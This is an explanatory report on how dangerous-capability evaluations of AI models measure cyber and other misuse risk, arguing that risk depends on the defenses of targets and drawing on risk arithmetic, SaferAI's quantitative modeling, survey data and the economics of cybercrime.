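# Why misuse risk from AI depends on the defenses of its targets

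## What misuse evaluations measure and where defenses come in

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, a task that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's computer network or planning a biological attack. The models tested are general-purpose ones that answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long jobs without supervision. Testers usually run these evaluations before a model's general release, to learn how useful it would be to someone who meant harm.

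Companies and governments rely partly on misuse evaluations when they decide whether to release a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts. During 2025, several developers could not rule out, from their own tests, that a new model would give novices meaningful help toward biological weapons, but they released the models with extra safeguards.

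Much of the testing happens inside the companies that build the models. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, compared this with the alternatives. Employees know the model best, but they may lack expertise in a particular threat and may have reason to play down risks if they think the company wants to release it. Outside contractors bring wider knowledge but often have to sign nondisclosure agreements. An independent body could also oversee the tests or run them itself. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has a center in the Commerce Department now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In July 2026, the two published a joint assessment of a Chinese model's hacking ability, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The American center's independence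 is in some doubt because its staff have begun reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### The working vocabulary

Misuse risk is the expected harm from people deliberately using an AI model to hurt others, with each possible harm weighted by its probability. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, since renamed, gave nearly the same definition in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines.

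Testers start from a threat model, an account of who might do harm with the AI and how. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asked for this account to identify the malicious task, the people who might attempt it, how they would use the AI, and how that use would lead to harm. For example, one threat model might describe a gang that uses AI to hold thousands of fraudulent conversations at once, while another might describe a state agency that uses it to look for unknown flaws in a firewall. In both cases the AI probably helps with only some of the tasks involved, and the attack can still fail at any of the others.

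Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with a model than with a baseline, which is the tools and help the attacker would have without it. The size of the uplift depends on which baseline is chosen. A new model might help a novice much more than a search engine would, but add almost nothing to what the novice could do with last year's model, which is already available to download. A claim of uplift is therefore hard to interpret without a stated baseline.

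*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two forms of uplift. "Capability uplift" lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, meaning those that require more skill, novelty and resources, while "throughput uplift" makes attacks faster and more numerous. A model can greatly increase throughput without making any single attack more sophisticated, and a test only for new skills will miss this.

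A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer or regulator requires additional safeguards. Developers set out their thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that also states what they will do when a model reaches one. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of these practices remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have started to write some of them into law. Companies largely develop the threat models behind the thresholds themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that OpenAI consults outside experts on its threat models but approves them internally, without third-party validation.

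### Four kinds of test and the targets inside them

The cheapest test is a set of written questions on, say, laboratory practice or network security. The model's answers are scored against a marking key or by an expert.

A capture-the-flag puzzle is an isolated hacking exercise. The designers hide a token, the "flag", in a small computer system, and the model proves that it got in by finding the flag.

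A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people can safely test attacks and defenses. It is larger and more realistic than a puzzle, and the model usually has to combine many steps to reach its goal.

The last kind is the uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. For many tasks, this is the only direct way to learn what a person and the AI can do together. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to consider starting with inexpensive tests, which may be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and to move to more expensive ones when the first results are worrying or unclear.

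The designer of any of these tests has to choose a target, and every target has a defensive posture. This posture consists of the protections the target has in working order, including its ability to notice an attack, respond to it and recover. A company that has an alarm system but ignores its alerts therefore has a worse posture than you would expect from a list of its equipment. A hardened target follows good practice and has people or systems that watch for attacks and respond to them. A weakly defended target lacks basic protections or does not maintain them.

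Some testers say how well defended their targets are. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one of the British institute's ranges as a small, weakly defended company network and a later one as having stronger security controls. More often, testers leave the level of defense unstated. The designer of a capture-the-flag puzzle normally builds in at least one way to reach the flag, so that the puzzle can be solved, and includes no active defender. One benchmark in the NIST assessment of Kimi K3 gives the model a known vulnerability and measures whether it can build a working attack from it, so the target is necessarily unpatched software.

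A question set specifies almost nothing about the target. An expert who marks an answer as "useful to an attacker" must have some victim in mind, and two experts may well imagine different ones. Uplift trials have a similar gap when the product is a document. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, derives its study design from the developers' safety frameworks. Those frameworks largely require non-expert users, help that makes the production and use of a weapon reliable, and a material gain from expert-level instruction. The researchers compare groups with and without the model, and experts grade the attack plans. The three requirements cover the attacker and the help but not the defenses an attack would face, and grading a plan doesn't test it against a suspicious supplier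 or a health service.

The public does not know whether the Trump administration's voluntary tests of the hacking ability of leading American models use hardened targets, weakly defended ones or no particular target. The administration finalized the tests in August 2026, but the official who announced this gave no immediate details of the metrics, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration had still not released the framework in September.

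The result of testing a burglar depends on the building as well as the burglar's skill. Suppose a burglar fails to break into a bank vault on Monday, then gets into a house within seconds on Tuesday because the owner left the door unlocked. Both results are accurate, and the burglar's skill hasn't changed. But Monday's result is a poor guide to how worried the town should be, because the town has one vault and several thousand houses. It would help to know how many of the houses are unlocked and what people keep in them.

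The U.S. AI Safety Institute pointed out that someone attacking a computer network can sometimes let a model try the same thing many times, but an attack on a closely monitored system may need to work the first time. A model that succeeds one time in ten could be quite dangerous to an organization that never notices the failed attempts, but of little use against one that responds to the first failure. So the same score can mean very different levels of danger, even if a successful attack would do the same damage.

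### The claim and its rival

This report examines the claim that how much harm people can do with a model depends partly on the defenses of those they attack. On this view, an evaluation used to judge risk should state how well defended its target was, and the judgment should rest on the defenses that real targets have, including the poor ones. The view rests on the empirical proposition that crude attacks, repeated at scale against weakly defended people and organizations, can do more total harm than sophisticated attacks on hardened targets. This could be true in one domain and false in another.

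The U.S. AI Safety Institute supported parts of the claim. It wrote that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone" and named society's defensive measures among the other causes. It recommended that developers consider how prepared society is to defend against a given harm, and revise their estimates when that changes. Its four-part account of a threat doesn't list the target separately and covers it only through the mechanism of harm. But in an appendix on cyber misuse, the institute suggested that evaluators consider which real defenses a model would meet, such as intrusion detection and email filters, and how attackers and defenders might adapt to each other. Rodriguez and colleagues likewise wanted test environments to represent the networks and security controls of actual targets.

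*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) gives an example of capability scores that might look alarming alongside a more modest judgment of risk. The researchers wrote 100 technical questions of the sort an intruder might ask a chatbot and gave them to three leading models of the time. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests and answered between a third and a little over half correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda then considered how useful this help was to an attacker and judged the risk only moderate, because the help sped up familiar techniques but did not cut costs much or carry a complete novice through a whole attack. Those models date from 2024 or earlier and the judgment has surely aged, but the difference between the scores and the judgment is still relevant here. Most of the factors the researchers added concern the attacker's costs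 and motives, and defenses come in chiefly as something an attacker hopes to evade. The case therefore supports looking beyond capability more than it supports any specific way of counting defenses.

An attacker's sophistication almost certainly matters. Many targets are hardened because a failure there would be a disaster, and only a skilled attacker, or a model that replaces one, is likely to get through. Such attacks can cause tail harm, which is rare harm so large that it can outweigh many ordinary losses. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted that several of the costliest cyberattacks in history came from worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. One more event on that scale could outweigh a great deal of petty crime. Sophistication can also weaken defenses, since someone who finds a new flaw in widely used software makes thousands of careful organizations vulnerable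 on the same day. The case for counting weakly defended targets is compatible with all of this, because evaluators can count both kinds of target.

The rival view holds that tests should use hardened targets and measure capability alone. Any burglar can walk through an unlocked door, so testers need something like the vault to distinguish a master from a beginner. AI testers call this problem saturation. Bengio and colleagues explained that a benchmark no longer separates models once most of them score near the top. Defenses also differ between organizations and change over time, so a tester who builds today's average defenses into a score may have to redo the work next year. Results against a demanding, fixed target stay comparable across models.

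Lukošiūtė and Swanda set out a related objection to their own position: nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become threatening, so researchers should test broadly and treat the results as an early warning. They replied that research effort is limited and someone has to decide where to direct it. The objection is a good one, but it is a reason to test many abilities, not to test them on hard targets. Early warning might even call for some easy targets, because a model will usually succeed against those first.

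Much of the disagreement is about which step should account for defenses. Supporters of the rival view can accept that defenses affect risk and still hold that the evaluator should measure the model, while somebody else works out what the measurement means for hospitals, pensioners or power companies. That division of labor is reasonable if the second step happens, but a threshold that triggers safeguards directly from the test result skips it. Success against a hardened target is a strong sign that weaker ones are in danger too, but failure is weak evidence that they are safe. A developer reassured by the failure could release, without extra safeguards, a model that is able to break into a small clinic's systems. Outsiders are poorly placed to catch the mistake. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

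## Capability, sophistication and defense in one risk calculation

Some fairly simple arithmetic connects a test score to the harm that people might do with a released model. Divide the possible victims into groups with similar defenses, such as small medical practices or large banks. For each group, multiply four numbers together, then add up the results:

> Expected harm per year = the sum, over all groups of targets, of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

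The risk an AI model adds is the total risk when attackers have the model minus the total risk when they have only the baseline tools.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used nearly the same sum to compare developers' safety frameworks. They summed over types of attack instead of groups of victims, and combined the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes into a single number. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, kept these two quantities separate. AI can both draw more people into crime and let each criminal work faster, and they thought experts would judge these effects more accurately one at a time.

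### What a test observes

The number of attackers is the number of people or gangs that attack a group of targets in a year. It depends on the money to be made, the risk of arrest and the skill required. Testing an AI model provides almost no information about the first two.

The number of attempts per attacker depends on time and money. A test can provide some evidence about both if the testers record how long each attempt took and what it cost. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cited a finding by METR, a group that measures AI abilities, that AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labor on tasks that both could do. With similar savings, an attacker could afford many more attempts, although other tasks, such as moving stolen money, might still limit the attacker.

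Capability tests come closer to measuring an attack's chance of success than any other part of the risk calculation. Defenses mainly affect this chance, though good backups also reduce a target's losses when an attack succeeds. But a test measures the chance of success only against its own target and under its own conditions. Anterola and colleagues took their evidence of AI ability from a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. They considered this the best public evidence available, but warned that it did not directly estimate how often real cybercrime succeeds.

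The loss per successful attack is estimated from records of past incidents. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) reports that the size of cyber losses is widely studied, but most estimates of their likelihood are still qualitative. Average losses should be interpreted carefully because a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, according to *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026).

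Even the total harm from cybercrime is uncertain. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. Anterola and colleagues used a rough figure of $500 billion for yearly harm from cybercrime, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure is global and includes spending on defense, so the two aren't directly comparable. But a risk threshold based on complaints alone would probably miss most of the harm.

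Attackers can misuse a model only if they can get hold of it, so Anterola and colleagues multiplied the total by an exposure factor. They set it at 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's service and lower for one with restricted access. It can exceed 1 for a model that anyone can download, because users can copy it and remove its safeguards.

### An invented example

Suppose two AI models are ready for release. Model A can breach 10 of 100 hardened targets that nobody could breach before. Attackers try each of these targets once a year and use the model on nothing else, so there are 10 additional breaches a year. Model B can't breach any hardened target, but it makes crude attacks much cheaper. Attempts on weakly defended targets rise from 500 to 5,000 a year, and one in five still succeeds, so there are 900 additional breaches a year.

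| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test with hardened targets | 10% | 0% |
| Attempts per year, before and after release | 100, then 100 | 500, then 5,000 |
| Chance of success, before and after release | 0%, then 10% | 20%, then 20% |
| Additional breaches per year | 10 | 900 |

A tester who used only hardened targets would rank A as the more dangerous model and might see no reason to worry about B. But if each breach of a weakly defended target costs $100,000, B causes $90 million of additional harm a year, and A is worse only if each breach of a hardened target costs over $9 million.

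Some breaches cause larger losses than that, and the possibility of rare, extreme harm is a serious reason to use hardened tests. The example therefore doesn't prove that models like B are worse. Its ranking depends on the number of attempts and the loss per breach, which the test score doesn't include.

The example also depends heavily on the condition that attackers use A on nothing else. A model that can get into a well-run bank can presumably get into a badly run dentist's office too. If A were as cheap to use as B, criminals would use it on both, and A would be more dangerous by any measure. The condition makes sense if A is slow or expensive, or if its developer gives access to only a few people. So the example describes two models well only if they differ in speed, price or availability as well as skill.

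### Adoption and impact

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued more generally that capability scores provide only part of what a risk analysis needs. A risk analyst normally identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and what its consequences will be. Benchmark designers identify a hazard when they choose an ability to test. The score supplies part of the frequency estimate, because criminals are more likely to use a tool that works. The rest of that estimate, and the whole estimate of consequences, require other information.

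In this account, whether attackers adopt an AI tool depends on whether it cuts costs, lets an attacker reach many victims at once, requires little expertise and gets past existing defenses. The tool's impact depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in people who could not have attacked before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda used phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into handing over passwords or money, to show how far AI's abilities can exceed criminals' use of them. Researchers had demonstrated that AI could write effective phishing emails, and the technology was cheap and easy to use. Yet the FBI detected no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group recorded a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away website names. Lukošiūtė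 and Swanda inferred that writing the emails was probably not what limited the criminals. If so, a model could become much better at writing them without greatly increasing the number of attacks.

They acknowledged that slow adoption might also explain the figures, which are now too old to be much evidence about current models. Their other reason for doubt was the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most credulous people reply. If he is right, a benchmark of how convincing an AI's emails are would measure a quality that many scammers don't want.

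The case study of chatbots did not measure attackers' costs or count how many attackers used the chatbots, so its judgment of moderate risk was informed opinion. It also listed developments that would be more worrying, including a much more accurate model, without safety training, that anyone could download. Downloadable models have improved a great deal since then.

### An attempt to estimate every factor

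Researchers led by the nonprofit SaferAI have tried to quantify all four factors. Their paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), builds nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, victim and attack. The attackers range from amateurs with budgets of up to $1,000 to the top hacking units of leading states. The researchers favored combinations that were common in the past and dropped any that were unrealistic, unlikely to benefit from AI or very similar to another.

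They inferred the strength of the defenses from the type of victim rather than choosing it separately, assuming that a small firm has modest protections and a large firm has better ones. This is reasonable as an average, but it leaves out the large company that neglects its security, which might be the most attractive victim.

Their most detailed scenario concerns ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The victims are firms with 75 to 250 employees that generally get the basics of security right, so they are not the weakest targets. Without AI, the researchers estimated, about 10 gangs carry out this kind of attack, and each makes about 200 attempts a year. About 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs roughly $0.8 million, for a total of about $102 million a year. Only about a fifth of the loss is ransom, partly because most victims refuse to pay.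 The rest is the cost of recovery, so the criminals' income understates the harm they do.

All of these inputs are uncertain. The researchers could say only that the number of gangs was probably between 1 and 40, and that range alone would move the total from about $10 million to about $410 million. In the companion paper on methodology, Murray and colleagues report that they checked whether one expert reviewer was paying attention by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent. The expert objected to all three.

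The researchers then estimated how AI would change each factor. Trials with real attackers would give the most direct evidence, but they are expensive, sometimes impossible, and quickly out of date. Reports of AI-assisted incidents were still too scarce to rely on. So the researchers used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each, one of hacking puzzles and the other of real software flaws. They asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that a certain task was the hardest an AI model could reliably do, and then to estimate quantities such as how many gangs would attempt a given attack or how likely one stage of it was to succeed.

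The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each expert made estimates alone, discussed them with the others and then revised them. The small-firm ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert. Repeating this for every scenario would have taken too long, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds. They then drew many random combinations from the estimates to get a range of possible totals instead of a single figure.

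Murray and colleagues distinguished several kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. Volume uplift is the number of attempts per year with AI divided by the number without it, where the number of attempts is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts per attacker. In the invented example, Model B has a volume uplift of 10 and an efficacy uplift of 1, so it multiplies attempts by ten but doesn't change the chance of success. Target uplift is the extent to which AI lets attackers move from smaller victims to larger, richer and possibly better-defended ones. Model A's effect is closer to target uplift. The researchers found no simple equation for target uplift and looked for signs of it by comparing small victims with large ones.

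In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline. The increase was largest in the scenario where amateurs use phishing to redirect a company's payments. An AI that could do every task in both benchmarks raised the estimates significantly further. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario.

Comparing small and large victims gives some support to the idea that weaker targets bear much of the additional harm. As AI improved, the estimated number of gangs attacking small firms with ransomware rose substantially, as did their successes. The number attacking large firms barely changed, and successes against them rose only modestly. Results for sabotage of electricity companies were less clear. The number of attackers targeting large companies grew relative to the number targeting small ones, especially at the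 highest level of AI ability, which might be a sign of target uplift. Yet successful attacks rose less against the large companies. Because a successful attack on a large victim usually does more harm, counts of successful attacks don't show where most of the harm falls.

This is weak evidence, mainly because a language model supplied the estimates for the large firms and for all the electricity companies. In the small-firm scenario, where the researchers could compare the model with human experts, its probabilities were fairly close to theirs, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. For ransomware against large firms, the model's estimates even implied that the AI of 2025 reduced the harm. The researchers attributed this partly to the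 model's tendency to give narrower ranges than those in the baseline.

The human experts also disagreed most about quantities. The volume of attacks, which accounts for all of the additional harm from a model like B, is therefore among the least certain parts of the calculation.

Murray and colleagues advised readers not to base decisions on the exact numbers. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the method, one of the modelers said that its main limitation was probably its reliance on two benchmarks. Some experts had complained that the benchmark task they were shown had little to do with the stage of the attack they had to judge. The team planned to add evidence from cyber ranges and incident reports. AI has advanced considerably since October 2025, so the results for an AI that can do every benchmark task are probably now the better guide.

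### When multiplication misleads

Murray and colleagues left out any response by defenders, on the grounds that attackers tend to adopt new tools sooner. The invented example leaves it out too. Model B causes 900 additional breaches only if the success rate stays at one in five however many attempts there are. If the wave of attacks persuaded some owners to update their software and the rate fell to 10%, there would be 400 additional breaches, costing $40 million. At 2% there would be none, because 5,000 attempts would produce the same 100 breaches as before.

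The success rate could fall even if no defender reacted, because attackers who start with the easiest victims have to move on to harder ones when they make ten times as many attempts. It could also rise if attackers learn from their failures. Anyone who uses the formula should therefore estimate the success rate at the new volume of attacks rather than reuse the old one.

Expected losses can be added in this way even when the events are connected, as long as the averages are right. But connected losses happen together, so the average year is a poor guide to the worst one. Happening together can also make each loss larger. If attackers disable 900 clinics at different times over a year, each clinic can send its patients to a neighbor and hire someone to repair its computers. If all 900 go down on the same morning, there may be no neighbor to help and not enough people to do the repairs, and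 the cost per clinic could be far above $100,000.

Computer worms, which spread by themselves, are an extreme case. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a 2026 report from the AI policy research institute GovAI, considers what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write elite-quality attack code. Its risk model and a small survey of experts and forecasters suggested that data-damaging worms would plausibly cause billions of dollars of additional harm a year. When respondents assumed this ability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. GovAI ran the survey in 2025, before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, so the answers don't reflect what later models can do.

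Connected targets also make it harder to say how well defended a group is. The economist Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguished three ways in which individual efforts can combine, building on work by Hirshleifer (1983), and illustrated them with the defense of a city:

- **Total effort:** security depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when all the builders add to the strength of one wall.
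- **Weakest link:** security depends on whoever does least, because attackers can come over the wall at its lowest point.
- **Best shot:** security depends on whoever does most, because the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

All three occur in computer security. When volunteers each check part of a shared program, its security depends on their total effort. A network that any employee's password can open is only as secure as the most careless employee. If one expert can find a flaw and fix it for everybody, the best defender protects the rest.

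Varian then calculated how much effort people would make if each weighed only their own costs and benefits. When security depends on total effort or best shot, the person with the most to gain relative to the cost does all the work, and everyone else benefits without contributing. When it depends on the weakest link, the person with the least to gain relative to the cost sets the level for everyone, because nobody benefits from making more effort than the person who makes the least.

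Group size also matters. Suppose people value security equally but it costs some of them more than others. A larger group is more likely to include somebody who can provide security cheaply, which makes the group safer when security depends on total effort. It is also more likely to include somebody who finds security very expensive, which makes the group less safe when security depends on the weakest link.

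A hospital might have ten suppliers that can all see its patient records, nine with excellent security and one with poor security. If an intruder can get in through any supplier, the hospital's risk depends on the one with poor security. A test against one of the other nine would be a good guide if the best defender protected everybody, but here it would understate the risk. Even a test against a target with the average defenses of all ten would make the hospital look much safer than it is.

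Varian also sketched a contest in which an attacker and a defender respond to each other, and the chance of a breach depends on the difference between their efforts. The outcome depends on the ratio of each side's cost of effort to what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the defender makes just enough effort that the attacker gives up. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible, and the attacker keeps attacking.

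In a contest like this, making attacks cheaper has no effect at first, because the attacker still gives up and the number of attacks stays at zero. Once the attacker's ratio drops below the defender's, attacks start and continue. An analyst who forecast attacks by scaling up the previous year's count would have missed this change, because that count was zero. AI can also delay the change by cutting defenders' costs, but only for defenders who use it. A small firm may be able to assign no more than one part-time technician to defense.

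## Why weakly defended targets were often spared, and what cheaper attacks change

In Varian's contest, an attacker gives up if attacking costs too much compared with the likely gain. Something similar may explain why many organizations with poor security have never suffered a serious intrusion. If so, these organizations are safe only while attacks remain expensive.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, make this argument about what they call trailing-edge organizations. These rely on old software, employ too few security staff and take a long time to install fixes. A leading-edge organization, such as a big technology company, spends heavily on security and can change its defenses quickly. The argument has four steps:

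1. Many organizations are weakly defended.
2. Most of them escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers were scarce and each attack took a lot of their time.
3. AI reduces the time and skill an attack requires.
4. Many targets that were not worth attacking therefore become worth it.

The explanation in step 2 is the part most open to dispute, because labor is only one of the things that may have held attackers back.

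### How weak the defenses are

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) covers 2,112 businesses questioned between August and December 2025. Only 34% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. Just under half required two-factor login, which needs a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year.

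The averages mostly reflect "micro" businesses, the smallest and most numerous group. Large businesses have much better defenses, but they also report more trouble:

| | Micro businesses | Large businesses | All businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require two-factor login | 43% | 90% | 47% |
| Trained staff in the past year | 14% | 84% | 19% |
| Have a formal plan for responding to incidents | 21% | 76% | 25% |
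| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 69% | 43% |
| Suffered a cybercrime in the past year | 17% | 48% | 19% |

Weak defenses are common, but most firms have some protection. About four in five had up-to-date protection against malicious software, and three in four had firewalls, but only 24% had controls in all five areas that the government's basic security certificate covers. The lack of a written policy can also matter less than it seems, since a shop with three laptops that update themselves has little need for one.

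### Two costly delays

A written rule doesn't guarantee much either. Equifax, an American company that keeps credit records, had a policy on installing fixes, an executive responsible for security and regular audits. In March 2017, it learned of a serious flaw in software it used, and its staff began installing the fix at once. They missed one old application, and intruders got in through it in May. The company took 76 days to notice. Murphy and Stone report that the intruders, who worked for the Chinese state, took records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had found eight weaknesses in how Equifax handled fixes and advised automating the process. Equifax had not followed that advice, and it relied on employees to know what software was running where.

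WannaCry, also in 2017, was a worm that locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom. Its makers didn't have to discover the flaw it used, because hackers had leaked a tool that the U.S. National Security Agency had known about for years. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, so computers with the fix installed were immune. The worm caused over $4 billion in losses and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, but ransom payments totaled only about $250,000.

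In both cases, slow or incomplete updating was enough to allow enormous harm. But neither group of victims is a good example of targets that become worth attacking only when AI reduces the effort required. Equifax held records on much of the American population, so it was already worth a great deal of a skilled attacker's time. WannaCry spread by itself, so each additional victim took its makers almost no effort. The argument depends more on organizations that updated their software just as slowly and that nobody attacked.

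### Why most organizations escaped

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) sought to explain why only a small fraction of internet users seemed to become victims each year, when close to two billion people were online and neglected even basic precautions. He distinguished between scalable attacks, such as bulk scam email, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, and non-scalable attacks, which take work on each victim, such as researching one company's finance director in order to deceive her.

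An attacker who works on victims one at a time reaches far fewer people than one who attacks many at once, so needs victims who are worth far more than average. Wealth is so concentrated that few people qualify, and most people therefore never experience most kinds of attack.

The British survey fits this pattern. In the past year, 38% of businesses noticed phishing, which criminals can send to everyone, but only 3% suffered any cybercrime other than phishing.

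Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) adds that a real weakness may not be profitable to exploit. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. In Varian's terms, an attacker who targets many users at once faces their total effort rather than the weakest link.

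Attackers also have to find the right victims. In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley concluded that most assets escape "not because they are impregnable but because they are not targeted." He considered a population in which one target in 10,000 is profitable and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Signs that reliable are hard to find, so most profitable targets escape too.

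Murphy and Stone put more weight on the shortage of trained attackers. They argue that vulnerable companies far outnumber these attackers, partly because people with the same skills can earn a comfortable living in legal jobs. This is plausible, but they infer the shortage mainly from the number of exposed companies.

If attackers spared weakly defended targets only because they lacked labor, cheap labor from AI removes that obstacle. If they also lacked a good way to choose victims or to turn access into money, AI would have to help with those problems too before attacks rose much.

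Some organizations that seem to have been spared may have been breached without noticing. The survey counts only the breaches that businesses noticed, and if Equifax took 76 days to notice its breach, a firm with no security staff might never notice one. That could explain part of the gap in reported breaches between micro and large businesses. Unnoticed breaches can't be the whole explanation, because ransomware is very hard to miss and only 1% of businesses reported it.

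### What cheaper labor changes

Suppose an attack on a small firm takes $2,000 worth of skilled work and brings in $40,000 when it succeeds. The attacker breaks even if one attempt in 20 succeeds. If AI cuts the cost to $200, one in 200 is enough. In Herley's example, the visible sign would then have to be only about 50 times as common among profitable targets as among unprofitable ones, instead of 500 times. Firms would become worth attacking even though their defenses and money hadn't changed.

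Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, applied similar reasoning to software. They used a simple model of what an attack is worth to a criminal:

> Value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and building the attack

A program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. Criminals have therefore concentrated on popular software, even though its makers defend it best. If a language model can find simple flaws cheaply, obscure software becomes worth attacking as well. Even a firm that installs every fix promptly could then be exposed, because it may depend on a little-known program whose maker has never looked for flaws.

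Carlini and colleagues also expected language models to weaken the trade-off between breadth and depth. Attackers have had to choose between generic attacks on millions of victims and tailored attacks on a few, because tailoring took human effort. In Herley's terms, AI could make some non-scalable attacks scalable.

The models' mistakes would not prevent this. If 10% of attempts fail because a model wrongly identifies a flaw, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value, provided nobody responds to the failures.

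Some of the attacks that Carlini and colleagues tried were still too expensive for wide use in early 2025. The researchers expected this to change, and cited a small model that was more accurate than the original GPT-4 was at launch, at a hundredth of the price. AI has become much more capable since then, so cost is now a weaker reason to doubt that such attacks will be widely used.

Cheaper labor also makes it easier to attack rich, well-defended companies, and criminals will probably attack both these and weakly defended ones. A gang with time for 100 attacks a year picks the 100 best prospects. If it gains the capacity for 10,000, it can attack the same 100 as well as thousands of firms it used to skip. How much harm this adds depends on how much those firms have to lose.

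In a survey of British businesses, the median cost of the year's most disruptive breach was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. Because the typical loss is so small, an increase in ordinary incidents might do only modest harm unless it was very large or brought more of the rare, expensive ones. The survey's designers say it measures those expensive incidents poorly.

The survey shows no such increase so far. The share of businesses that noticed a breach or attack was 50% in 2023/2024 and 43% in each of the next two years. The share hit by ransomware fell from 3% to 1% in the latest year. If AI had already made small firms much more attractive targets by 2025, the survey would probably show some sign of it. But the interviews ended before the 2026 models came out. Intrusions in which investigators identified AI's role, such as a campaign against FortiGate firewalls, are more direct evidence.

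### Whether defenders can keep up

AI also helps defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modeled a race to find flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Suppose the program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender independently finds and closes D. On average, the number left for the attacker to use is:

> Usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

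If there are ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find two, the attacker can use 1.6 of them on average. That figure rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but later helps the defender, who by then has fixed almost all of them.

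Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated searching could favor either attackers or defenders in the short term. It could push both sides through the range that favors attackers, but it could also lead them to find the same flaws, which favors defenders.

The model counts a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, but at a trailing-edge organization somebody still has to install the fix. Suppose the software's maker and the attackers each find eight of the ten flaws, but one customer has installed only two of the eight fixes. By the same formula, attackers can use an average of 6.4 flaws against that customer, instead of the 1.6 they could use if it had installed all eight fixes. The number could be higher because attackers can learn about a flaw from its published fix, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to shorten the time this takes. The same progress in AI that makes organizations safer when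 they install fixes promptly could make slow ones more vulnerable.

In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that there would "almost certainly" be a digital divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. The NCSC's main reason was that it saw only a remote chance of everyone having access to AI for defense by 2027.

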